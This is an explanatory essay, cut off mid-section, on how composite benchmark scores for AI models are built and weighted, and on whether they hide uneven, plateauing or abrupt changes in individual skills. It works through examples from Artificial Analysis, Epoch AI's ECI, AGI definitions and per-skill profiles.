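# Do aggregate benchmark scores hide uneven and abrupt progress in AI models?

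## What a composite score is, and what it could hide

A composite score is one number computed from an AI model's results on several tests, called benchmarks. Independent organisations publish composite scores for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and readers use them to judge which model is strongest and how fast the technology is improving. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with rules for scoring them. On GPQA, for example, every item is a doctoral-level science question that a web search will not answer, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Other benchmarks consist of jobs, such as fixing a software fault, and the model is scored on whether the fix works. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by such scores.

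Even a single benchmark score is therefore an average, and it can hide very different results. METR, a research organisation, sets AI systems tasks of known length and keeps a running record of the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model solved about a third of the tasks on every attempt, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate of about one half is a fair description of only that last group.

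A tester can group items by the skill they require, such as mathematics, coding or translation, and score each group separately to produce a capability profile. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that too few categories may conceal important peaks and dips, while too many make the profile unwieldy. A composite merges the categories into one score. Each component has a weight, which is how much a change in that component moves the total. Most composites are also compensatory, meaning that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

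### Why people want one number

The most obvious reason to combine benchmark results is to rank models. A buyer with forty columns of results needs some rule for combining them to tell which model came first. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the rule for one widely quoted index, which is a weighted average of four categories that count for 25% each.

Tracking progress over several years is harder, because a benchmark can only distinguish between models within a certain range of ability. Two early models would both score zero on a very hard mathematics test, even if one were much better than the other, and two recent models would both come close to full marks on an easy test. The second problem is called saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines as the loss of reliable power to tell the leading models apart. Many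 benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. Testers then move on to harder ones, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. Epoch AI, a research institute, built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare such models by linking 41 benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them.

A long series of scores can also be used for forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on its scale, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and projected this trend to October 2028. The method assumes that a single number can capture a model's capabilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues say this is "of course not the case", and they adopted the method mainly because it was the simplest thing to try.

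### An invented example

Suppose a developer releases Model A and then two successors, B and C, six months apart. A tester measures five skills, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and gives them equal weight. The last column shows a different successor to B that scores four points higher than B on every skill.

| Skill | Model A | Model B | Model C | B plus 4 on every skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 44 | 68 | 48 |
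| Coding | 50 | 56 | 60 | 60 |
| Factual recall | 60 | 60 | 60 | 64 |
| Chart reading | 45 | 49 | 52 | 53 |
| Translation | 55 | 61 | 50 | 65 |
| Mean | 50 | 54 | 58 | 58 |

The mean rises steadily from 50 to 54 to 58. Mathematics gains 4 points from A to B and 24 from B to C. The second gain is a jump, meaning a gain much larger than expected from the skill's own earlier trend or the composite's. Factual recall does not change while the mean rises 8 points, which is a plateau. Translation loses 11 points from B to C, which is a regression.

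With five equal weights, each point gained or lost in one skill moves the mean by a fifth of a point. Mathematics adds 4.8 points to the mean, translation subtracts 2.2, and the small gains in coding and chart reading add 1.4, for a total gain of 4.0. The model in the last column also gains 4.0, but without a large gain or loss in any one skill. A reader who sees only the means can't tell it from Model C.

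A reader who knew Model B's profile and heard that the mean had risen by four might reasonably guess the scores in the last column. The guess would be right for coding, one point off for chart reading, 20 points too low for mathematics and 15 too high for translation. Residuals are these gaps between the actual score on a test and the score predicted from the composite. In this example they cancel out because the guessed scores have the same mean as the actual scores.

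### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When people say that an average score hides things, they can mean that a model is better at some tasks than others at a given time, that its abilities improve at different rates, or that some of them change abruptly. People conflate these claims, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

Testers can establish unevenness from one model on one date by measuring several skills, putting the results on a comparable scale and looking at the spread. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) did something close to this for a set of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that 29.5% of model pairs swapped rank order between science questions and questions on art and sports. That matters to a buyer, but it doesn't show how any of the models reached its scores.

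It takes scores from at least two dates to compare rates of improvement. A model's abilities can be uneven but improve at similar rates, or be even at one date but improve at different rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports both similar and different rates. It measures time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In data from early 2025, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but they were growing at similar rates. In contrast, horizons on a mathematics contest doubled about every three months, while the horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system took about 20 months to double.

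The domains that METR examined differed widely in both level and rate of growth, but none showed clear signs of slowing below exponential growth. These figures do not rule out sudden jumps. METR calls the individual results noisy, and a trend line through a handful of leading models would be a poor way to detect a jump.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical case in which a model improves everywhere but its relative unevenness stays the same. Gans pictures the model's knowledge as a bridge on pylons, with alternating spans of two and eight metres, where the long spans are the dangerous ones. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to one and four metres. Every part of the bridge is now safer, but anyone who crosses it still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans. This is a toy example with no measurements, but it shows that a weak spot can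 persist even when progress is smooth and proportionate.

Of the three claims, abrupt change requires the most evidence, because it has to be compared with an earlier trend. That takes scores from at least three dates, and preferably more. With only Models B and C, nobody could tell whether a 24-point gain in mathematics was a jump or the skill's usual pace. Release dates also matter, because a fast but smooth improvement looks like a step if the tester sees only its start and end.

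Abrupt change can also leave unevenness almost the same. In Model B, the weakest skill is mathematics, at 44, and the strongest is translation, at 61. In Model C, mathematics is the strongest, at 68, and translation the weakest, at 50. The profile has nearly reversed, but the gap between best and worst has grown only from 17 points to 18. A tester who tracked only that gap would report that little had changed.

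### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Much of this discussion uses the word "jagged", which at first meant only unevenness. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They assigned some to work without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work.

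The experimenters gave other consultants a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), reports that 84% of those without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction. The "jagged frontier" is the irregular border between tasks within GPT-4's abilities and tasks beyond them, which looked about equally hard to the people doing them.

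This is good evidence that the border exists and that skilled people misjudge it. However, it concerns people working with one model in 2023, not the model's own scores. The experiment used one deliberately chosen hard task, so it cannot show how irregular the border is overall. Because GPT-4 stayed the same throughout, the experiment also cannot show how fast models' abilities change or whether they jump.

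Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, has since popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence", and Morris and colleagues have defined jaggedness more strictly, as unevenness relative to a human profile. People are uneven too, so on this definition a model counts as smooth if it has the same peaks and valleys as the human baseline, or if it beats people by the same margin at everything. Comparing models with people also addresses a weakness in the invented table, where 68 in mathematics and 50 in translation might only mean that the translation test was harder. A model can therefore be human-level on average and still have a profile unlike any person's. Morris and colleagues also propose a jaggedness index, which itself condenses the spread into one number.

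In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner described three ways the profile of AI abilities could change: models could pull further ahead where they are already strong, improve evenly across the board, or catch up where they are weak. She expects important weaknesses to persist for some time, and argues that the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them deserve more attention than the end point.

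### What would count as an answer

Every average discards information. Nobody can recover the five numbers from their mean of 58, so in that trivial sense the answer to the title question is yes. The loss becomes a serious problem when the composite leaves out something a reader needed to know.

Different readers need different information from a composite score. A translation agency that moves from Model B to Model C because the average is four points higher loses 11 points in the one skill it uses. In Gans's terms, users care about reliability on the task in front of them but usually see only a general signal of quality. Someone who watches for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, needs to know about a jump in that ability even if no other ability changed. A reader who wants to know only whether this year's models are broadly better than last year's may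 lose nothing by relying on the composite. If skills mostly rise together, the composite will also predict each of them fairly well, with small residuals, and will hide little from any reader.

The omission must also be larger than the measurement error, and many reported differences are not. A benchmark is a sample of the questions a tester could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes the usual check. When each item is marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on N items is √(p(1−p)/N). The tester divides the observed difference between two models by the standard error of that difference, √(SE₁² + SE₂²). A result above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual if chance were the only cause.

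Suppose that each skill in the table is tested with 400 items. Near the middle of the scale, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points and each difference between two scores has one of about 3.5, so a change in a single skill needs to reach about 7 points to stand out from sampling error. The jump in mathematics and the fall in translation easily exceed that threshold, but the gains in coding and chart reading don't reach it. The mean uses all 2,000 items, so its threshold is about 3 points, and its four-point rise exceeds that.

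Plateaus are hard to prove. A flat result in factual recall between models B and C is easily consistent with a true gain of four points, the same as the gain in the mean. More questions would help, and so would comparing the two models question by question. When both models tend to miss the same questions, their scores share much of the sampling error, and a paired comparison removes that shared part. A result may also be flat because the test is saturated and can't show further gains.

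Fine-grained profiles also produce false positives. A tester who checks 50 skills, none of which has changed, should expect two or three to cross the usual 5% threshold by luck, and some of those will look like regressions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, re-analysed a public leaderboard with a correction for this problem and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. The 29.5% of pairs that changed places between science and art-and-sports needs the same caution, because two nearly tied models can swap order by chance.

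Sampling error is only part of the noise. The harness, which is the software and settings used to run a model, can also differ between leaderboard entries. Ho and colleagues note that the results they collected from outside sources generally did not use the same harness for every model. An apparent loss of 11 points in translation could therefore come from a change in the test conditions, and adding more test items would not reveal this.

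## How composite scores are built and weighted

The designers of a composite score must decide how much each test counts toward the total. They set these weights by hand, infer them from the scores with a statistical model, or take them from a theory of intelligence or a list of work tasks. The weights limit how far a jump or a loss in one skill can move the total.

### Weights set by hand

Artificial Analysis publishes a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, groups nine benchmarks into four equally weighted categories.

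| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across office apps | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
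| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work at the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

A change in one benchmark score moves the index by that change times the benchmark's weight. Suppose a model solves 20% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 0.10, and its successor solves 80%. The 60-point gain adds 60 × 0.10 = 6 points to the index.

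Weighting shrinks losses in the same way, and gains elsewhere can cancel them. If the successor's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rises from 20% to 60%, the index falls by 40 × 0.05 = 2 points. A gain of about 13 points on FrontierCode (13.3 × 0.15 ≈ 2) would offset that fall, leaving the index unchanged even though the hallucination rate had tripled.

Real models can tie for similar reasons. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 on version 4.3 of its index. Fable scored higher on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a scientific programming test that was then part of the index. Astra scored higher on AutomationBench-AA and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 59.1% to Fable's 52.0% on the latter. That 7.1-point lead raised Astra's index score by 0.7 points relative to Fable's.

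A model's category scores can also differ widely from its total. Raschka (2026), who records index scores in an online gallery of model designs, calculates a separate score for each of the four categories. In his snapshot of 2 November 2026, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 31.7 for General, 18.9 for Coding and 13.0 for Science, all more than five points from its official total of 26.0. The differences between categories may partly reflect harder science tests, but judging that would require other models' category scores.

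The weights also make some questions count far more than others. The 40 physics problems in the CritPt subset share 10% of the index, so each is worth 0.25 of a point. The 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience share another 10% for accuracy, so each is worth about 0.003 of a point. One physics problem counts as much as 75 factual questions. Small tests are also noisy. By the square-root formula for sampling error, a score near 50% on 40 problems has a standard error of about 8 points, which adds about 0.8 of a point of noise to the index.

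A high score on one benchmark in the index can make up for a low score on another, but several of the benchmarks score individual tasks much more strictly. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that completes every objective of a task but breaks one of its guardrails gets zero for the task. On FrontierCode, a software change that fails any blocking check also scores zero. Good work on other tasks can still make up for these zeros.

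A benchmark's influence on the ranking depends on both its stated weight and how widely the models' scores differ. If all the leading models score between 88% and 92% on a benchmark weighted at 15%, it can separate their composite scores by at most 0.6 points. A benchmark weighted at only 5% can separate them by up to 2 points if their scores span 40 points. Saturation therefore removes most of a benchmark's influence even while its stated weight stays the same.

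### Weights inferred from the scores

Nobody at Epoch AI assigns weights for the ECI. The index uses item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three kinds of unknown number: the capability C of each model, the difficulty D of each benchmark and the slope α of each benchmark. A formula connects them to the score a model should get:

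expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises past difficulty, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%, with a steepness set by the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points.

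All the unknowns must be estimated together from the score table. In the original version of the method, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. They used least squares, which finds the values that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which starts from loose assumptions about every unknown and uses the scores to estimate a range of plausible values for each. A model's published ECI is the mean of its range, with a 90% interval around it. The fit doesn't use release dates or information about computing power.

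The Bayesian version also models noise explicitly. In it, actual scores follow a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, with mean μ (the expected score) and standard deviation 2σ√(μ(1−μ)), where σ is a noise level that the fit estimates for each benchmark. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near 0 or 1 provide little information about ability. The fit then uses all of that model's scores.

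The formula depends only on the difference between capability (C) and difficulty (D), so adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. So would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these scores are fixed, the two models have no uncertainty intervals, and any other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

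Although nobody sets the weights, they exist, and Epoch AI describes the index as giving more weight to the benchmarks that "carry the most signal". The formulas show roughly what that means. One extra unit of capability raises the expected score by αμ(1−μ), and the noise is 2σ√(μ(1−μ)). Dividing the first quantity by the second and squaring the result gives the usual measure of how much a score reveals about ability:

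approximate weight = α²μ(1−μ) / (4σ²)

A benchmark therefore counts for more if its scores rise steeply with capability, if its results are consistent with those of the other benchmarks, and if the model scores in the middle of its range. The term μ(1−μ) is 0.25 for a model with an expected score of 50% and about 0.01 for one at 99%, so the benchmark has about 25 times less weight for the second model than for the first. Even if two models have taken the same benchmarks, their ECIs can depend mostly on different ones.

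Suppose a model had only two scores, 72% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and the tests were equally noisy. The ARC-AGI score alone would suggest an ECI of 150, and the WeirdML score alone would suggest 140. The best fit to both is about 148.5, much closer to the ARC-AGI estimate because that test has the steeper slope. The scoring is still compensatory, because the strong result offsets the weak one, but the size of the offset depends on the tests' slopes and noise, and leaderboard readers don't see it.

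The choice of benchmarks also affects the weighting. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves is essentially the same as doubling its weight, even though the questions are unchanged. The noise estimates in the Bayesian version could reduce this effect a little, since a half-length test gives noisier scores, but they wouldn't remove it. Including several benchmarks that test nearly the same skill has the same effect. Ho and colleagues think their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If so, a jump in mathematics would raise the total through more than one benchmark. They suggest that users with different priorities could apply the method to their own selection of tests, or give some tests extra weight.

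A model's single capability estimate has to fit all its scores, so if the model excels in one field, the estimate predicts too low a score in that field and too high a score in the others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows this on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores "despite being very capable within their domain".

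A specialist model's ECI depends heavily on which tests it has taken, because the fit leaves out missing scores. If a coding model had four usable coding results and no others, its ECI would reflect only its coding ability. If it then took a few tests in other subjects, its ECI could fall even though the model hadn't changed. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for a few domains, including mathematics and software engineering.

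### Equal weights over human abilities

Unlike the two kinds of weighting above, the one in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes from a psychological theory of what intelligence consists of. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results. It adapts human tests for ten broad abilities and gives each ability 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI.

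| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose from 27 to 57, but that describes most of the ten abilities poorly. Three didn't change at all, including long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from one session to the next, which was zero for both models. Vision and hearing, which the tested GPT-4 lacked, account for 10 of the 30 points gained. The scale is too coarse, and two dates are too few, to tell whether any ability changed abruptly.

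Components within the equally weighted abilities have unequal weights. Speech recognition is worth 4 of the 10 auditory points, while rhythm and musical judgement are worth 1 each. GPT-5 earned 6 auditory points without scoring on rhythm, musical judgement or phonetic coding (the ability to tell speech sounds apart). Speech recognition also counts for as much in the total as arithmetic and algebra together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, points out that the theory of human abilities fixes the list of abilities but leaves the weights and the method of combining them to whoever applies it.

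Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weighting is a strong claim that all the abilities matter equally, not a neutral choice. His example is a system that is very fast but can't retain anything. He says such a system can't build on its experience, whereas a slow one with memory can still learn over time. He proposes weights based mainly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people, and partly on which abilities the others depend on. His illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed, and he wants testers to publish the equal-weight score alongside the weighted one.

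Reynolds's weights, however, raise GPT-5 from 57 to about 64 and GPT-4 from 27 to about 30 when applied to the table above. The missing memory lowers GPT-5's score less than before, because his set gives memory storage only 7%. GPT-5 is also strong in several of the abilities most closely linked to general intelligence in people. His complaint about a system with no memory is reasonable, but moderate changes to the weights of an average don't resolve it, because strengths elsewhere can still make up for a zero in any ability weighted below 100%.

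### Which mean to use

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it is compensatory, meaning that high scores offset low ones. A system could therefore look general while failing completely at something essential. He argues that human abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning uses working memory, and learning needs durable storage. Engineers find something similar in complex machines, where the weakest part can limit the whole.

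His alternative uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with a setting p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the ability scores. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further, and as p approaches −∞ it approaches the lowest score. Fourati computes the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results into one figure, which he calls the AUC (area under the curve). GPT-5 scores 58 on the arithmetic mean, 16 on the geometric mean, 0 on the harmonic mean and 24 on the AUC. The arithmetic mean is 58 rather than 57 because he used a slightly earlier total. GPT-4 scores 27, 0, 0 and 7 on the same four measures.

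GPT-5's ten published scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57, but their geometric mean is zero because one score is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces any zero with a tiny positive number. Using a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15, while using a hundredth gives about 39. The 16 that Fourati reports for GPT-5 therefore depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

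Changing the profile slightly shows what each mean responds to. The figures below use the floor of a millionth.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as published | 57 | 15 |
| Memory storage raised from 0 to 30 | 60 | 54 |
| Mathematics lowered from 100 to 70 | 54 | 15 |
| Full marks on nine abilities, zero on the tenth | 90 | 25 |

The memory gain raises the arithmetic mean by three points, and the mathematics loss lowers it by three. The same memory gain raises the geometric mean by 39 points, while the mathematics loss barely changes it. The geometric mean therefore makes the gain in memory much easier to see, but it can hide a large loss in a strong subject. A system with full marks on nine abilities out of ten would score only 25 on the geometric mean, with an AUC of about 38.

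A geometric mean also doesn't solve the problem when no score is close to zero. In the invented example from the introduction, Model C and the successor that gained four points on every skill have the same arithmetic mean, and their geometric means both round to 57.6. The geometric mean is sensitive to a very low score, but ordinary unevenness has little effect on it, and it doesn't show which skills changed.

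Fourati offers some outside evidence for the AUC. Different versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard puzzle benchmark. Those results are closer to GPT-5's AUC of 24 than to its arithmetic mean of 58. GPT-4's AUC of 7 is close to its score of about 6% on another hard reasoning test. These matches are weak support because a benchmark score depends on how hard its designers made the questions, and scores on an easier puzzle set would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

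The better argument for a strict mean is that some jobs need every ability at once. An assistant may have to read a file, remember last week's instructions and then calculate, and a gap in any of these abilities can make the whole job fail. Multiplying scores reflects that. An arithmetic mean is a better fit when users can give a model only the tasks that suit it and do the rest themselves, because they then benefit from its strengths whatever its gaps. Fourati himself recommends publishing the arithmetic mean beside the stricter one, and accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

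### Weights matched to a job

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six further composites, whose weights reflect how often each capability comes up in the tasks of a particular field. The fields are finance and accounting, strategy and operations, law, healthcare, engineering, and economics. The weights draw on a list of work activities modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

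The same change in a model can matter a great deal to one profession and drop out of the index for another. A rise of 40 points in the hallucination rate, which costs the general index 2 points, has these effects:

| Index | Weight on not making up answers | Effect of a 40-point rise in hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 15% | −6 |
| Finance and accounting | 15% | −6 |
| Healthcare | 10% | −4 |
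| Strategy and operations | 5% | −2 |
| Engineering | 0% | 0 |
| Economics | 0% | 0 |

The coding benchmarks Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode count only toward the engineering index, so even a 60-point jump on Terminal-Bench would not change the other five indexes. That is sensible for a law firm choosing a model, but an index for lawyers would be a bad way to watch for new abilities because it leaves out skills that lawyers don't use.

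The tests are less tailored to each field than the weights are. Artificial Analysis measures knowledge with questions from each field, but it measures "reasoning" with HLE-Diamond in all five indexes that include it, whether it describes that reasoning as statutory interpretation or sizing calculations. A model could improve at legal argument without improving on HLE-Diamond, and the law index would not reflect the improvement.

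### Scores that come from rankings

Some work, such as a business report, is hard to score as a percentage, but a judge can often say which of two reports is better. AA-Briefcase, the largest part of the Knowledge Work category, relies partly on AI judges that compare the quality of analysis and presentation in two models' submissions. Separate checks establish whether each submission meets the requirements of the task. Artificial Analysis combines the comparisons and checks into an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a rating rises with wins and wins against strong opponents count for more. In the standard chess version, a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

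Artificial Analysis then converts the rating so that it can be averaged with percentages. It subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 on medium effort, whose rating is fixed at 1,000, therefore enters the index as 25 out of 100. Each further 100 rating points adds 5 points on that scale and 0.75 of a point to the whole index, until the rating reaches 2,500, after which improvement adds nothing. The constants 500 and 2,000, which Artificial Analysis may update as models improve, determine how much winning comparisons counts relative to passing a coding test. Epoch AI's formula for the ECI also needs scores between 0 and 1, but Epoch AI leaves out Elo-style benchmarks rather than converting them.

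A cruder method would average each model's rank on every test, ignoring how far apart the scores are. In the invented example, Model C ranks first of the three models in mathematics with a score of 68, and it would still rank first with 45. A 24-point jump and a one-point gain therefore give it the same mean rank of 1.6, against 1.8 for Model B. Elo ratings keep more information than mean ranks, because a much better model wins more of its comparisons, but they still measure a model against its competitors.

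### When the tests change

All these calculations assume that the tests stay the same, but Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its index. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped three well-known benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. In its coverage of that release, VentureBeat reported that the tests were becoming obsolete almost as quickly as the models were improving. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 and removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the leading models. By November, the company had replaced, upgraded or removed all nine evaluations in the June version.

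Revising an index can lower scores without any change in the models. Suppose a test that counts for 10% of the index is nearly saturated, with a strong model at 90% and a weaker one at 85%. The designers replace it with a harder test, on which the two models score 30% and 5%. The strong model's index score falls by 6 points and the weaker one's by 8, so the gap between them widens by 2 points.

Something like this happened between June and September 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 and 50 on version 4.3, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 42 to 26, widening the gap between them from 18 points to 24. The best score on the index also fell, from 60 to 53, so a chart combining the headline scores from both versions would show a decline, even though the top models in September were newer and scored higher than Fable 5 on the September tests.

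The order of models can also change. On 17 August, Willison (2026) recorded OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 52 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 53. Three weeks later, on version 4.3, Luna had 38 and DeepSeek 36. Differences of a point or two may be noise, so the reversal is weak evidence about which model is better. The falls of 14 and 17 points are far too large to be noise, and they coincided with the introduction of a new set of tests.

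Removing a saturated test from an index also keeps the index from reflecting a later decline on that test. If a model released after June 2026 were worse at following instructions than earlier models, its IFBench score would no longer lower the index. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models and publishes the results separately, so readers can see a decline there.

A composite stays comparable across versions only if testers run old models on the new tests. That takes time and money, and some old models are no longer available. In Raschka's snapshot from early November, 87 of the models in his gallery had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a composite score on version 5.0. He keeps scores from the previous version in a separate field, because a difference between scores from two versions may reflect changes in the tests as much as differences between the models.

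The ECI has no break of this kind. Old benchmarks can stay in the fit, where they help estimate older models' scores and have almost no weight for newer models that have mastered them. However, Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so adding new results may slightly change an old model's ECI even if nobody has tested that model again.

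## How per-skill profiles are built

A capability profile reports a model's scores on several skills separately, without weighting them into a total. Its designers must still choose the skills and decide which test questions measure them. A bad choice can hide a jump in ability, as an average can, or show one that never happened. To build a profile, designers can sort whole benchmarks by subject, rate what each question demands, estimate several abilities together from a table of right and wrong answers, or compare models with people.

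### Grouping benchmarks by domain

The simplest profile averages a model's scores on mathematics benchmarks and, separately, its scores on coding benchmarks, without adjusting for any difference in difficulty between the two groups.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a way to correct for this. Each benchmark already has a difficulty and a slope from the general ECI. To calculate a model's mathematics index, Epoch AI keeps those values fixed and finds the ability that best fits the model's mathematics scores alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on the rest.

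A model needs only two benchmarks in a domain to get an index, so some estimates are very uncertain. To calculate a 90% interval, Epoch AI re-estimates the ability thousands of times, each time using a random sample of the model's benchmark results, with repeats allowed. With two benchmarks, a quarter of the samples contain only the first and a quarter only the second. The interval therefore stretches from the ability estimated from one benchmark alone to the ability estimated from the other.

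Epoch AI warns readers not to use these indexes to compare long-run progress between domains, because it scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. In each domain, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The invented figures below show the effect. "Raw" means ability before scaling.

| Model | Mathematics, raw | Mathematics index | Software, raw | Software index |
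|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 130 | 1.0 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 3.0 | 150 | 2.0 | 150 |
| A later model | 3.5 | 155 | 2.5 | 160 |

Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, raw ability rises twice as much in mathematics as in software, but both indexes rise by 20 points, so anyone comparing the two index lines would wrongly conclude that the gains were equal. The later model then gains half a unit of raw ability in each domain, but its software index rises twice as much as its mathematics index, so the same comparison would wrongly show a larger gain in software.

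Epoch AI points out that the scaling stretches a domain's whole history evenly, so a model's gain still stands out if it is far larger than its predecessors' gains in that domain. The indexes can also show a developer's models moving from below their general ECI to above it in a domain. They are therefore better for finding abrupt changes than for comparing rates of improvement.

Cybersecurity needed a separate procedure because the general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. A jump in hacking skill could therefore hardly move the general ECI, which matters to anyone watching for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, fits all the benchmarks together with its older least-squares method, and then calculates a Cyber ECI in the usual way. Some models, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general one.

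Grouping benchmarks by domain also depends on accurate labels, and a benchmark's name can be misleading about what it tests. A "reasoning" test may require specialist knowledge, and a mathematics test may depend on careful reading. A model that improves at careful reading could therefore score higher on the mathematics index without getting better at mathematics.

### Rating what each question demands

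In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate the questions directly instead of using the labels. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, the well-known puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

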